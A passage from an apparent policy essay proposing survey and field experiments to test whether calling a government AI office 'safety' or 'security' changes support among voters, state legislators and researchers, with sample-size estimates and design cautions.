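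A second version could keep the neutral name and vary the reason given for the office among accidents, terrorism, rivalry with China and extinction. This would test the argument separately from the name, since an office may win the most support with a neutral name and a frightening argument.

Besides saying whether they like the office, participants should divide a fixed budget between it and other public services, say whether companies should have to give it their models, and have the chance to send a real message to their representative. The researchers should ask again a month later, because an effect that lasts only minutes would not help an institute. They should also ask what participants think the office does. If the word "security" raises support by five points because people think the staff catch hackers, the office may lose those supporters when it publishes a paper on deceptive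 models.

If 60% of voters supported the office under one name and 65% under another, the researchers would need about 1,500 people per name, or 6,000 for four names, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need roughly four times as many to find out whether a difference of that size appears in one party but not the other.

The effect of the new words on officials needs a separate test. Using Schiff and Schiff's method, a think tank could offer every state legislative office the same briefing, titled "AI safety testing" for some and "AI security testing" for others, then count who accepts and later check who sponsors a bill. With some 7,300 offices, each title would go to about 3,650. A survey would be unlikely to reach as many. In Schiff's *How new issues become polarized*, 129 state legislators answered questions about AI policy, which would leave about 65 per title.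 Aides in the same building might compare emails, so it would be safer to give every office in a state the same title, although this would make the results less precise.

The equivalent test for researchers would use job advertisements or calls for grant proposals. Half would say "safety" and half "security", and within each half, some would promise freedom to publish while others would require official review. The number and quality of applications would show whether scientists mind the word or the secrecy they associate with it. The advertisements would have to offer real jobs with those conditions, because it would be wrong to waste applicants' time.

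The results might not last. Republicans in Washington came to dislike "safety" partly because of who used it, and many had heard Vance's or Sacks's opinion of the word before any researcher could test it on them. Researchers should therefore ask participants which politicians they associate with each name, and repeat the experiment after the next change of government.
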